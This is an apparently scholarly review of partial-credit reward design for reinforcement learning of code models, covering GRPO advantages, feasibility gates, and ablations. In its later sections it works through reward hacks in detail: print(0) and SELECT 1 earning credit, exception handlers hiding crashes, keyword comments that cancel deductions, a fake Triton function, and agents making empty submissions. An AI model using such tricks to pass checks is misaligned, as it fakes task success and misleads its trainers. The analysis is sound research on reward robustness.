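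Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. Suppose it also earns 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back then earn a net 1 point, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back also loses 3, and the same detour loses 2 points overall. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a real instance of this problem in 1998, in which their simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

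Potential-based rewards are safe because they cancel. With $\gamma = 1$, the total over a program of $T$ tokens is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The last step holds because the theorem requires the potential to be 0 at the end when there is no discount. The starting state $s_0$ is the prompt, which every program in a group shares, so every program's reward changes by the same amount.

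A syntax bonus given once on the finished program adds 0.1 to programs that parse and nothing to the rest, a difference that no potential can produce. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* about one-time bonuses for reaching a milestone. An agent can't collect such a bonus repeatedly, as the bicycle agent did, but the bonus can still change which course of action scores best.

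A designer could make the syntax credit satisfy the theorem by granting 0.1 while the unfinished program is free of errors and removing it at the end. But GRPO in its usual form compares only the total rewards of whole programs, so the credit would cancel out of every advantage, and a group of eight failures would remain degenerate. Potential-based credit can help methods that score individual tokens, but a reward that gives failed programs different scores under ordinary GRPO loses the theorem's guarantee.

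Giving up the guarantee can be worthwhile. Wang, Tang and colleagues tested bonuses without it in small grid worlds. In a task where an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, bonuses that a language model had written and revised raised the success rate from 2.3% to 97.6%. But in another task, bonuses that the language model wrote in a single attempt lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

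### When the correct program stays on top

For syntax credit, the designer also knows that every correct program parses and runs, so a policy that always writes correct programs is optimal with or without that credit.

Partial credit for code that runs can encourage trivial programs before the model can reliably write correct ones. Suppose that a real attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, and that the model can also write a trivial program that always runs. If a correct program earns 1 and a wrong one that runs earns $b$, real attempts earn $p$ on average, so the trivial program earns more whenever $p$ is less than $b$. For the Arctic reward, this happens when the success rate is below 10%. On Sijwali and Saha's ladder, where printing anything earns 0.6 of the functional score, it happens below 60%. As trivial programs become more common, the model also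 makes fewer real attempts that might succeed by chance. The incentive to write trivial programs is weaker if failed attempts often run, because those attempts also earn $b$, and it disappears if they always run.

A much larger reward for success does not always make training favor correct code more strongly. Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, considered exact matches too rare to learn from, so they also gave partial credit for database queries. A query that crashes loses 100 points, one that runs earns 1 point plus up to 100 for a partly correct answer, and an exact match earns another 1,000. But they compared only two queries at a time. When the two rewards differ, dividing by the standard deviation always gives the same pair of advantages, one positive and one negative, however far apart the rewards are. When compared with a crash, a wrong query that runs therefore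 gets the same advantage as a correct query would.

In Kulkarni and Srikumar's experiments, SQLCoder-7B's exact matches rose from 31.5% to 49.8%, and its share of queries with errors fell from 25.4% to 14.7%. CodeGemma-7B also made fewer errors, but its exact matches did not increase. Kulkarni and Srikumar did not train a model with a reward for exact matches alone, so it is unclear whether partial credit helped SQLCoder.

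A correct program can fail some terms, so these lack even the basic protection of the ladder. For example, a correct solver need not contain the word "backtrack", and a correct query need not resemble the reference. Only the weights can then keep correct programs scoring highest. Nair and colleagues show that giving the execution result at least half of the total weight is enough to stop a wrong query from outscoring a correct one. This protects the order of the rewards, but training uses advantages. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that its own weights keep total rewards in the right order without guaranteeing the advantages of individual tokens.

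Syntax credit also stops having an effect once the model has learned to write valid code, because every program in the group then receives it, but credit for keywords or similarity can keep favouring some correct programs over others.

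## The case for partial credit behind a gate

A gate is a compromise between rewarding every stage and rewarding only results. It means the designer doesn't have to rely on weights alone to score good programs above bad ones. *TRUST-SQL* puts the partial credit behind the gate, while Massoudi and colleagues gate the main reward and leave the small terms for syntax, schema and structure ungated.

Where to put the partial credit matters most when every program in a group fails the gate. If all of it is behind the gate, the programs get the same reward and the group is degenerate, just as under a binary reward. Small terms outside the gate can still distinguish between the failed programs, but they may favour the wrong ones.

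### A selection problem with strict rules

Massoudi and colleagues designed their own problem, so that the model would be less likely to know a standard solution from its earlier training. The task is to choose items from a list. Each item $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is its value on its own, and some pairs have an interaction $W_{ij}$, which adds or removes value when both items are chosen. If $x_i$ is 1 for a chosen item and 0 for any other, the score to maximise is

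$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} W_{ij}\, x_i x_j.$$

An answer is feasible if it meets all four kinds of constraint. The number of chosen items must stay within limits, some items require another item, some pairs exclude each other, and each group can supply at most one item.

A tiny instance has four items, A to D, with weights 5, 4, 1 and 1, and a solution must choose one to three of them. Choosing A and B together loses 8 points, while choosing C and D together gains 10. D requires C, A excludes D, and B and C belong to the same group.

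| Selection | Score | Constraint broken |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 + 4 − 8 = 1 | None |
| A, C | 5 + 1 = 6 | None |
| C, D | 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 | None |
| A, C, D | 5 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 17 | A excludes D |

A program that takes items in order of weight, skipping any that would make the selection infeasible, chooses A and B and scores 1. A more careful program, which always adds the item with the largest gain, ends with A and C. The best feasible selection contains the two items that look least valuable, and an infeasible selection has the highest score. Many of the real instances have the same trap, with interactions far larger than the weights.

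The policy writes a Python program to choose the items. The program reads the instance as JSON and has five seconds to print its selection.

### The reward term by term

The reward has three parts:

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.20\,R_{\text{exec}} + 0.70\,R_{\text{quality}}.$$

The execution part, $R_{\text{exec}}$, is a sum of several terms, so each term contributes only a fifth of its nominal size to the total.

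| Term | Nominal size | Effect on the total | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 | 0.10 | One block of reasoning, then one block of code |
| Syntax | 0.1 | 0.02 | The program runs without an error or timeout |
| Output schema | 0.1 | 0.02 | The output has a `selection` field |
| Structure | 0.2, later 0.04 | 0.04, later 0.008 | The code contains a listed keyword |
| Feasibility bonus | 0.3 | 0.06 | The answer breaks no constraint |
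| Violation penalty | −0.03 each, down to −0.2 | −0.006 each, down to −0.04 | The answer breaks constraints |
| "Lazy sort" deduction | −0.2 | −0.04 | The code contains "sorted" and "weight" but not "interactions" |
| Solution quality | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.70 | Zero if the answer breaks any constraint |

If the program crashes or runs out of time, the whole execution part is zero. The structure term falls to a fifth of its size after 40% of training.

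The quality score divides the answer's score by an estimate of the highest possible score. The estimate is the sum of the largest positive weights, as many as the limit on choices allows, plus the average positive interaction times the number of such pairs that could fit. In the tiny instance this gives (5 + 4 + 1) + 10 = 20, so C and D earn a quality score of 12/20 = 0.6.

Massoudi and colleagues give a reason for each part of the reward. Format gets little weight because a weak signal is enough to maintain the layout once the model has learned it. The syntax and schema terms help the model get past its first failures, and the schema check can be minimal because a separate check covers the constraints. The structure term is meant to steer early programs towards the relations between items, and then it fades. The deduction for lazy sorting, which they consider decisive, targets the untrained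 model's tendency to sort items by weight and ignore the interactions. Quality gets most of the weight so that the policy can't score well on the other terms alone, and the gate makes obeying the constraints the first priority. They chose the weights on these principles and did not search systematically for better ones.

Under this design, a program with an infeasible answer can earn at most 0.174, while one with an excellent feasible answer can earn up to 0.94. The small terms therefore have little influence on the advantages in a group that contains a good solution.

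The structure term may have had little influence in other groups too. Its list of 14 keywords includes `interactions`, `precedence` and `mutex`, which are also the names of fields in the input. A program that reads any of these fields earns the bonus, whatever it does with the data. If all the programs in a group earn it, the bonus cancels out of every advantage. Massoudi and colleagues do not report how many programs earned the bonus during training, or how many matched a keyword without using the idea behind it.

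### Results over three seeds

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO, sampling 64 programs per problem. They did three short training runs with different random seeds, each with 90 updates on four problems per update, or 23,040 programs per run. They then tested each trained model on 1,000 new instances, with one program per instance.

| Method | Feasible answers | Gap to best known score |
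|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 97.8% | 5.0% |
| Untrained model, best of 64 programs | 85.6% | 28.7% |
| Trained without structure terms | 74.8% | 34.7% |
| Trained with a minimal prompt | 64.4% | 47.8% |
| Simple greedy algorithm | 98.3% | 22.8% |
| Local search | 98.3% | 10.0% |
| CP-SAT | 98.3% | 1.0% |

The gap in the table is the average shortfall, over feasible answers only, from the best feasible score that any of the compared methods found. The untrained model does worse than a simple greedy algorithm even with the best of 64 programs. After training, a single program from the model beats local search and loses only to CP-SAT, Google's constraint solver, which used about six times as much computing time.

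The trained model learned to write programs that solved the problem, rather than ones that only looked right. Massoudi and colleagues analysed 2,935 of its programs that gave feasible answers and found that 99.8% used simulated annealing. This method makes small random changes to a selection and sometimes accepts a worse one, which lets it escape from traps like the one in the tiny instance. About 22% of the untrained model's distinct programs also resembled simulated annealing, but 29% of those compared each new selection with the best so far instead of the current one, so the search soon got stuck. The researchers also used a fixed rule to pick one program from each training run, then ran it unchanged on all 1,000 instances. These programs gave feasible answers 97.9% of the time, with a gap of 4.3%.

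The comparison with the untrained model shows that the training worked, but not which parts of the reward were responsible. The same recipe also worked on job-shop scheduling, a standard problem of assigning operations to machines, where 99.3% of answers were feasible and the gap was 6.1%. The ablations, which change one part of the recipe at a time, all concern the selection problem.

### What the ablations can show

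The most relevant ablation replaces the hard gate with a soft one. An infeasible answer keeps its quality score but loses 0.15 for each of the $N$ constraints it breaks:

$$R_{\text{soft}} = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \text{quality} - 0.15\,N)\big).$$

In the tiny instance, the infeasible selection A, C and D has a quality score of 17/20 = 0.85 and breaks one constraint, so it earns 0.70, more than the 0.60 for the best feasible answer. The feasibility bonus and violation penalty nearly offset this advantage in the total reward, but if both programs earn all the other credit, the infeasible one still gets 0.664 and the feasible one 0.660. Under the hard gate, the infeasible one gets 0.174.

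With the soft gate, only 57.4% of the trained model's answers were feasible. The average gap, which counts each infeasible answer as 100%, rose to 43.5%, against 4.1% for the original. The 42.6% of answers that were infeasible account for nearly all of that gap. The soft-gate model's feasible answers were about as good as the original's, though they may have come mainly from easier instances. The high share of infeasible answers fits the incentive in the tiny example, where the soft gate can make breaking a constraint worthwhile. But Massoudi and colleagues tried only one size of penalty, and a penalty of 0.3 would have put the feasible answer well ahead in the example.

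The ablation without structure terms is harder to interpret because it changed several things at once. It removed the keyword bonus, the lazy-sort deduction and the penalty for each broken constraint. The execution part instead gave 1.0 for a feasible answer, 0.5 for an infeasible one, 0.1 for output without the right field and 0 for a crash. An answer that broke one constraint now earned as much as one that broke ten, so in a group with no feasible answers, the model earned no extra reward for breaking fewer.

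Massoudi and colleagues attribute the drop to 74.8% mainly to the missing lazy-sort deduction. However, that deduction targets programs that ignore interactions, and the main failure was broken constraints, so the missing violation penalty is at least as plausible a cause. A run that removed only the keyword bonus would show whether the bonus helps, but they don't report one.

The results also vary widely between seeds. In another experiment, the researchers changed only how the quality score estimates the highest possible score, using the sum of the largest positive interactions instead of a multiple of their average. The new estimate is arguably sounder, since no selection can exceed it, but the share of feasible answers fell to an average of 70.4% across three runs. One run did as well as the original, at 98.5%, while the other two reached only 57.5% and 55.2%.

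The ablation without structure terms probably followed the same pattern. Massoudi and colleagues report only its average and a standard deviation of 19.2 points, which would fit one run near 97% and two near 64%. If so, all three runs with the original reward succeeded, compared with one of three with the reduced reward. Even if the two rewards were equally good, the four successes would include all three of the original's runs by chance one time in five.

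The reward was not enough by itself. With the full reward but a minimal prompt, only 64.4% of answers were feasible. The standard prompt includes instructions to analyse the problem, propose a search strategy and criticise it, along with a warning against simple greedy methods.

### Gates when success is rare

A model that never passes a gate gets no guidance from it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, recommends a hard gate once a model succeeds some of the time but warns against one at the start, when every attempt fails.

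Massoudi and colleagues' model was past that point from the beginning. They repeated the training with extra logging and reconstructed 1,284 groups, of which 86% contained at least one feasible answer. Groups of 64 answers averaged 23 feasible ones early in training and 51 late in training. The hard gate therefore rarely left the model without a signal, and these experiments can't show what would have happened if feasible answers had been rare.

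In the other 14% of groups, only the small terms could help. The share of such groups was 11% early in training, 18% in the middle and 14% late. It should have fallen if the small terms had helped the model with problems it couldn't yet solve. The problems differed between stages, so this is only weak evidence against the small terms.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, tried a gate on a task where success was extremely rare. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model as an agent that repairs software over up to 15 turns, using tools to read files, edit them and submit a patch. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 0.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The result of a whole attempt earned

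$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the patch passes the tests,}\\ 0 & \text{if it changes the code but fails,}\\ -1 & \text{if it is empty,}\\ -2 & \text{if the agent never submits one.} \end{cases}$$

Each turn could also earn up to 0.4 for correct format, a working tool call and the choice of tool. If the reward simply adds these amounts, an agent that makes 15 valid calls and never submits can earn 6 − 2 = 4, while an agent that submits a failed patch after five turns earns at most 2. With training, the share of attempts that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4%. In some attempts, the agent repeated the same kind of file search until it ran out of turns.

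Sun and colleagues' gate withholds the credit for individual turns unless the agent submits a patch that changes something. After 75 updates with this gate, the agent submitted in 93.8% of attempts, but the share of solved problems stayed at 0.2%. It changed the code before submitting in only 22.4% of attempts. In about 71%, it submitted without changing the code, up from 28% before training. The gate stopped the agent from collecting credit turn by turn, but the penalty for an empty submission was still one point smaller than the penalty for not submitting, and the model learned to make empty submissions.

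They also compared gate conditions. Training collapsed without a gate. Requiring a solved problem prevented the collapse, but submissions and code changes increased more slowly than when the gate required only a submission. An easier condition can therefore give the model something to learn from when success is rare, although here the model learned to submit patches and did not solve more problems.

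### Credit for reasoning once the tests pass

Several other designs use a gate to refine a model's successes instead of guiding it through failures. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a 7-billion-parameter code model with a neural network that scores the reasoning before the code. The score counts only if the program passes every test:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\cdot R_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

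The last term is zero whenever a test fails, so it can't help a group in which all the programs fail. It helps when they all pass, because it still separates good reasoning from bad, whereas a binary reward would give every program the same score. Partial credit usually has almost the opposite purpose. The model averaged 58.5% across four sets of coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when the reward used only the test result and format.

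Fan and colleagues also tested the gate itself. When they added the reasoning score to the reward without a gate, the score rose almost to its maximum within 50 updates while the model's coding ability stagnated. A soft gate, which multiplies the score by the fraction of tests passed, worked better than no gate but worse than the hard gate. This is stronger evidence for gating a neural scorer than for gating syntax credit, because a model can't fool a parser in this way.

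Their results also suggest that gated and ungated credit can work together. They trained one model with CodeRL's four-step ladder, one with gated reasoning credit, and one with both. The percentages they report correspond to 40, 42 and 45 solved out of 166 problems. The combined model led by only three problems, and on the hardest problems it solved five, while the ladder model solved six and the gated-credit model solved seven.

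In *H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026), which tested mathematics problems, a correct answer scored 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its reasoning, and a wrong answer scored nothing. Accuracy was 45.7% with this hard gate, 41.3% with a soft gate and 39.1% with no gate. The test set had only 46 problems, so these figures amount to 21, 19 and 18 correct answers, and the differences are too small to rank the designs with any confidence. More convincingly, without the gate, 34.2% of the wrong answers still got high marks for reasoning.

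A gate protects only the reward terms behind it. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write tests that reveal bugs. A useful test needs an input on which the buggy program goes wrong and the correct output for that input. Each correct half earns one point on its own, but credit for individual reasoning steps is added only if both halves are right.

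The share of useful tests from a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 11.0% to 28.8% on the main benchmark with this reward and a second method for learning from near misses. But the share of tests with a correct output and an input that reveals no bug also rose, from 28.8% to 58.6%. These tests are easy to write, since any simple input will do, and they still earn one point, which the gate did not affect.

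In the other kind of near miss, the input reveals the bug but the expected output is wrong. Gan and colleagues handle this case without relying on the reward. They run a reference program to get the correct output, show that output to a copy of the model, and train the original model to match the copy's predictions. This lets the model learn from a failed attempt without making the whole attempt more likely.

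### How strict the condition should be

A model can also meet the gate's condition superficially. *AutoTriton* (2025) trains a model to write code in Triton, a language for programs that run on graphics processors. Its reward is zero for code that lacks the marker `@triton.jit`, which declares a Triton function. *AutoTriton* reports that the model can get around this rule by writing a fake Triton function that the program never calls. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) cites this as an example of reward hacking that a rule about the code's structure did not prevent. Massoudi and colleagues' gate is harder to fool because it checks the program's answer against the constraints.

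*COBALT* (2026) has an even easier condition. A reply only needs a valid format to qualify for a bonus of up to 0.1, which rewards long reasoning that contains certain keywords. An invalid format reduces the reward by 0.9. Passing every test earns 1.0, so the bonus can't put a failed program ahead of a correct one in the same format, but it can give two failed programs different rewards based on the length of their reasoning.

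At the strict end, *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) rewards a CUDA kernel's speed only if the kernel passes every test. This avoids trading correctness for speed, and a fast kernel that gives wrong results has no value anyway.

A strict cut-off works less well when the main goal is a matter of degree. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes models trained to give shorter answers without losing quality. With a binary reward, multiplying the reward by a length factor has the same effect as a gate, because a wrong answer earns zero either way. With a continuous quality score, a gate needs a chosen threshold, and training with such thresholds was unstable and produced answers that were too short. Multiplication reduced length while keeping quality at the level of ordinary GRPO. Massoudi and colleagues had a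 natural threshold, since an answer either obeys all the constraints or does not.

### Fading the partial credit

A designer can also limit partial credit over the course of training. Massoudi and colleagues reduce the structure bonus as training proceeds, but this step is weaker than it appears. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which cancels the reduction in any group whose rewards differ only by that bonus. Removing the bonus entirely would avoid this problem. They did not test a version with a constant bonus, so the effect of their schedule is unknown.

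Better evidence for fading comes from outside programming. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that received credit for the quality of each turn. When the weight on this credit stayed constant, the turn scores kept rising, but the final results got worse after update 30. The agent ran out of room before delivering a video in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the final result counted.

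Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented most of this damage. On three of the four types of task, the agent scored 0.568 on average, slightly above the 0.559 from rewarding results alone. On the fourth, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 from rewarding results alone. The early credit helped mainly on one type of task, and only because it ended before the agent had learned to exploit it. Sijwali and Saha got their best result from the opposite order, with a binary reward first and partial credit afterwards, so the right time for partial credit may depend on the task and on what the model can already do.

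## How a program can earn syntax, schema and structure credit without solving the task

Supporters and critics of partial credit disagree about how much of it a useless program can earn. Because the reward formulas are public, anyone can settle most of this disagreement by writing a program that does only enough to pass a check and adding up its score. Whether training produces such programs is a separate question that depends partly on how the training method treats small bonuses.

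### Programs that only have to run

The one-line program `print(0)` earns 0.6 of the functional score on Sijwali and Saha's ladder because it parses, runs and prints something. The table compares it with other programs for a problem with ten tests, none of which has the answer 0.

| Program | Tests passed | Functional score |
|---|---|---|
| Right algorithm with a missing bracket | 0 | 0 |
| Right algorithm with a misspelt variable name | 0 | 0.2 |
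| `print(0)` | 0 | 0.6 |
| Attempt that handles one case in ten | 1 | 0.64 |
| Attempt that handles nine cases in ten | 9 | 0.96 |

Going from ignoring the problem to handling a tenth of it adds only 0.04.

A program can also earn this credit while still attempting the problem. In Python, an exception handler runs when the code it covers crashes. Adding a handler that prints 0 lets a crashing attempt finish normally, which raises the score from 0.2 to 0.6 without fixing the bug. The handler doesn't lower the score on tests that the attempt passes. A weak model therefore earns the most reward under this ladder by trying the problem and hiding the crashes.

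*RLPF* (2026), a method for training models to write fast programs, uses a similar ladder. It gives wrong output a higher reward than a crash, on the assumption that a program that prints an answer is closer to success. That is reasonable for most serious attempts, but a program that only prints a constant gets the same credit.

The database equivalent of `print(0)` is `SELECT 1`, a valid query that reads no table and returns the number 1. It earns 0.1 under the reward in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* and 0.2 under the one in *TRUST-SQL*, which both give credit for any query that runs. *Think2SQL* also describes a term that compares only the number of rows in the two results:

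$$R_{\text{rows}} = \min\left(\frac{n_{\text{query}}}{n_{\text{reference}}},\ \frac{n_{\text{reference}}}{n_{\text{query}}}\right).$$

If the question asks for a single figure, such as the number of customers, the reference query returns one row. `SELECT 1` also returns one row, so it gets full marks on this term.

### Fields and keywords

The reward that Massoudi and colleagues designed for their selection puzzle has more checks, but a very short program can pass most of them:

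```python
import json
# graph
print(json.dumps({"selection": {"variables": []}}))
```

This program never reads the problem. It runs, its output has the `selection` field, and its comment contains one of the listed keywords. Choosing nothing also can't break most of the constraints, since no chosen item lacks its prerequisite, clashes with another or overfills a group. The only possible violation is the minimum number of items. If the reply has the right layout and the code passes a light structural check that comes first, its reward early in training is

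$$0.10 + 0.20 \times (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 - 0.03) = 0.174.$$

A program that tries to solve the task but breaks one constraint earns the same as the empty program, provided it also contains a keyword. If its answer breaks five constraints, it earns 0.15, less than the empty program. A program that crashes or runs past the five-second limit gets only the 0.10 for format. The penalty for each violation is meant to guide failed programs towards feasible answers, but it also makes choosing nothing one of the safest options for a program that can't solve the task.

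The feasibility gate keeps the empty program's reward far below that of a good solution. In the four-item example from the previous section, choosing C and D earns 0.66. Choosing A alone takes hardly any thought, but it is also feasible and earns 0.415. On the hardest training instances, item weights range from −2 to 2 and interactions from −20 to 20, so one item on its own adds almost nothing to the quality score, and a feasible but trivial answer would earn little more than 0.24.

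The keyword check accepts a match anywhere in the code, including in comments and inside longer words. "Knowledge" contains "edge" and "paragraph" contains "graph". The line `sys.setrecursionlimit(10000)`, which is common in competition programs, contains "recursion" even if the program isn't recursive. A recursive function earns no credit unless one of the listed words appears.

The deduction for lazy sorting is just as easy to avoid. It applies only to code that lacks the word "interactions", so adding the comment `# ignores interactions` cancels it. The same comment earns the structure bonus, because "interactions" is also on the keyword list. For a program with no other keyword, the comment adds 0.08 to the total reward early in training, twice as much as the syntax and schema terms combined. Using Python's `sort` method instead of its `sorted` function can also avoid the deduction.

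Comparing a program's structure with a reference solution is harder to fool than searching for words, but it can still give credit to a wrong program. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes how PPOCoder compares syntax trees and the flow of data between variables. In the task of printing the largest number, a program that uses `min(nums)` instead of `max(nums)` has the same data flow as the solution and a syntax tree that differs by a single name, but it prints the wrong answer unless all the numbers are equal.

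### Naming the right tables and columns

Schema-linking credit has two weaknesses, and only one of them, the failure to penalize extra names, depends on the formula. Suppose the question is which customers spent more than 100 euros, and the reference query is `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE spent > 100`, which uses one table name and two column names. Extra names in a generated query don't reduce its credit under the formula in *ReEx-SQL*, but they lower the Jaccard similarity that Pourreza and colleagues use.

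| Query | Correct? | ReEx-SQL | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE spent > 1000` | No | 1 | 1 |
| `SELECT name, id, email, phone, city, spent FROM customers` | No | 1 | 0.43 |
| `SELECT name FROM customers JOIN orders ON id = customer_id GROUP BY id HAVING SUM(amount) > 100` | Yes | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The second query lists every customer with every column. Jaccard similarity penalizes this padding, but ReEx-SQL's term does not. Neither formula penalizes the wrong limit in the first query. The third query calculates each customer's spending from the individual orders. It returns the right customers if the `spent` column holds the same totals, yet both formulas give it less credit than either wrong query.

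Zhang and colleagues' structural score in Progress-SQL also ignores values. They replace values with placeholders before comparing the queries so that the score reflects only structure. The first query in the table gets full marks for structure and 0.75 for its overlap of adjacent tokens, for a combined similarity of 0.875.

ReEx-SQL also rewards exploration. The model can run trial queries before its final one, and if the final query is wrong, more trial queries earn more credit. Repeating a trial query cancels this credit, but `SELECT 1`, `SELECT 2` and `SELECT 3` count as three different queries. With the best weights *ReEx-SQL* reports and a standard logistic curve for the exploration term, a final query with the wrong limit earns about 7.9 of 12 points after those three trials.

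That is still less than any correct query in the right format, which earns at least 8. The margin is tiny in the worst case, but a correct query scores close to 8 only if it shares few names with the reference and the model repeated a trial query along the way.

### Why a small weight gives little protection

Designers usually give these terms small weights so that the reward for solving the task dominates. This works when at least one program in the group solves the task. If none does, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight, as it does with the 0.1 in the Arctic reward.

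Take a group of eight programs without a solution, of which four parse and earn a bonus $b$. The mean is $b/2$, and every reward is $b/2$ away from it, so the standard deviation is also $b/2$. The advantages are

$$\frac{b - b/2}{b/2} = +1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0 - b/2}{b/2} = -1,$$

whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.01. The tiny constant that implementations add to the standard deviation changes this only if the bonus is about as small as the constant itself.

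*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a formula for the advantages of correct and wrong answers that also applies to a bonus of any size. If $n^+$ rollouts get the higher of two rewards and $n^-$ get the lower, each higher-reward rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, so its update is stronger when fewer rollouts get the higher reward. The paper warns that a correct answer reached by luck gets a large advantage when correct answers are rare. An empty program that earns a bonus also gets a large advantage when few other rollouts earn it.

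The table shows how the advantages change when a full solution, which earns 1 plus the bonus, replaces one of the four programs that don't parse. It includes RLOO for comparison because RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Group | Program | GRPO, bonus 0.1 | GRPO, bonus 0.01 | RLOO, bonus 0.1 | RLOO, bonus 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solution | Parses | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.057 | +0.006 |
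| No solution | Does not parse | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.057 | −0.006 |
| One solution | Solves the task | +2.62 | +2.65 | +1.04 | +1.00 |
| One solution | Only parses | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| One solution | Does not parse | −0.54 | −0.40 | −0.21 | −0.15 |

When even one program in a group solves the task, both RLOO and GRPO give a negative advantage to programs that only parse. The methods differ in how much they reward parsing when no program in the group solves the task. With a bonus of 0.1, RLOO gives a solution in the first kind of group 18 times the advantage it gives a program that only parses in the second. Under GRPO the ratio is only 2.6, and reducing the bonus further barely changes it.

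RLPF's ladder gives failed programs one of four small rewards, from −0.05 to 0.10, but these can still produce large advantages under GRPO. If a group of eight failed programs has two at each stage, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Multiplying all four rewards by ten would give the same advantages.

The division also magnifies reward differences that don't reflect program quality. A busy machine might make one program run past its time limit while an equally bad one finishes. If the other rewards in the group are nearly equal, that chance timeout can determine the direction of the update. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's updates that grows as the rewards in a group get closer together.

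One remedy is to leave out the division. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this step separates GRPO from its variant Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean. Dr. GRPO therefore gives the same advantages as RLOO, apart from a constant factor. But *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division works as an adaptive step size, adjusting the size of the update to each prompt.

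Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, tested GRPO without its division by the standard deviation of rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with up to 1 point for format and between −3 and 3 points for correctness. With ordinary GRPO, the model used the right format 76.3% of the time. Without the division, it did so 0% of the time, averaged over five runs, although its accuracy was nearly as good (29.3% against 30.2%). The division can therefore make a small reward term effective, which helps if the term rewards a format the model has to learn but does harm if it rewards empty code.

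Even without the division, the protection is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. If no group contains a solution for many updates in a row, AdamW can turn tiny advantages into steps of normal size.

Liu and colleagues also varied the weight of an easy reward term. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with one reward for the right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within that limit, like writing valid syntax, is much easier than solving the task. Under GRPO, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to hard competition problems by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

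### Normalising each term separately

Several recent methods normalise each reward term before adding the terms together. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (*MO-GRPO*, 2025) worried that GRPO follows whichever term varies most. They prove that when the terms are uncorrelated and groups are very large, a term's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward.

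The MO-GRPO paper's translation experiments rewarded English-to-Japanese translations for accuracy and readability. The readability score penalises difficult Japanese words. Under GRPO, a small Llama model eventually stopped using Japanese characters, and one of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO divides each reward term by its own standard deviation, so both have a similar influence, and the model went back to writing Japanese.

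The same method can make things worse for syntax credit. Correctness usually has a much larger weight than syntax, so it already dominates in a group that contains a solution. Giving the two terms equal influence removes that advantage. The next table uses the earlier group, which has one solution, four programs that only parse and three that don't parse.

| Program | GRPO, bonus 0.1 | Separate terms, equal influence | Separate terms, syntax weighted 0.1 afterwards |
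|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | +2.62 | +3.42 | +2.72 |
| Only parses | −0.25 | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| Does not parse | −0.54 | −1.67 | −0.51 |

When the terms have equal influence, a program that only parses gets a positive advantage even though the group contains a solution. Reducing the bonus before the division wouldn't help, because the division cancels any weight already applied. Ichihara and colleagues present this as a benefit, since nobody has to tune the scale of each term, but a designer who wants syntax to matter less needs the scale to affect the advantage.

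Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, can apply the weights after normalising, which produces the last column. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch. In a batch made up of this group and the earlier one without a solution, the small weight works as intended: the solution gets about +3.7, while a program that only parses in the other group gets about +0.14. But in a batch with no solutions, the rescaling brings the advantages for parsing back to +1 and −1.

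Their coding experiment fits this arithmetic. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 problems, with credit for the share of tests passed and for short correct answers, and then added credit for code that runs without an error. The added term reduced the share of programs with errors on all four benchmarks, with both ordinary GRPO and GDPO. With GRPO, the average share of tests passed rose by 0.9 to 2.4 points on three benchmarks and fell by 0.7 on the fourth. With GDPO, it fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Some of these changes are small enough to be chance, but a loss with GDPO would be expected because separate normalisation gives an easy term more influence.

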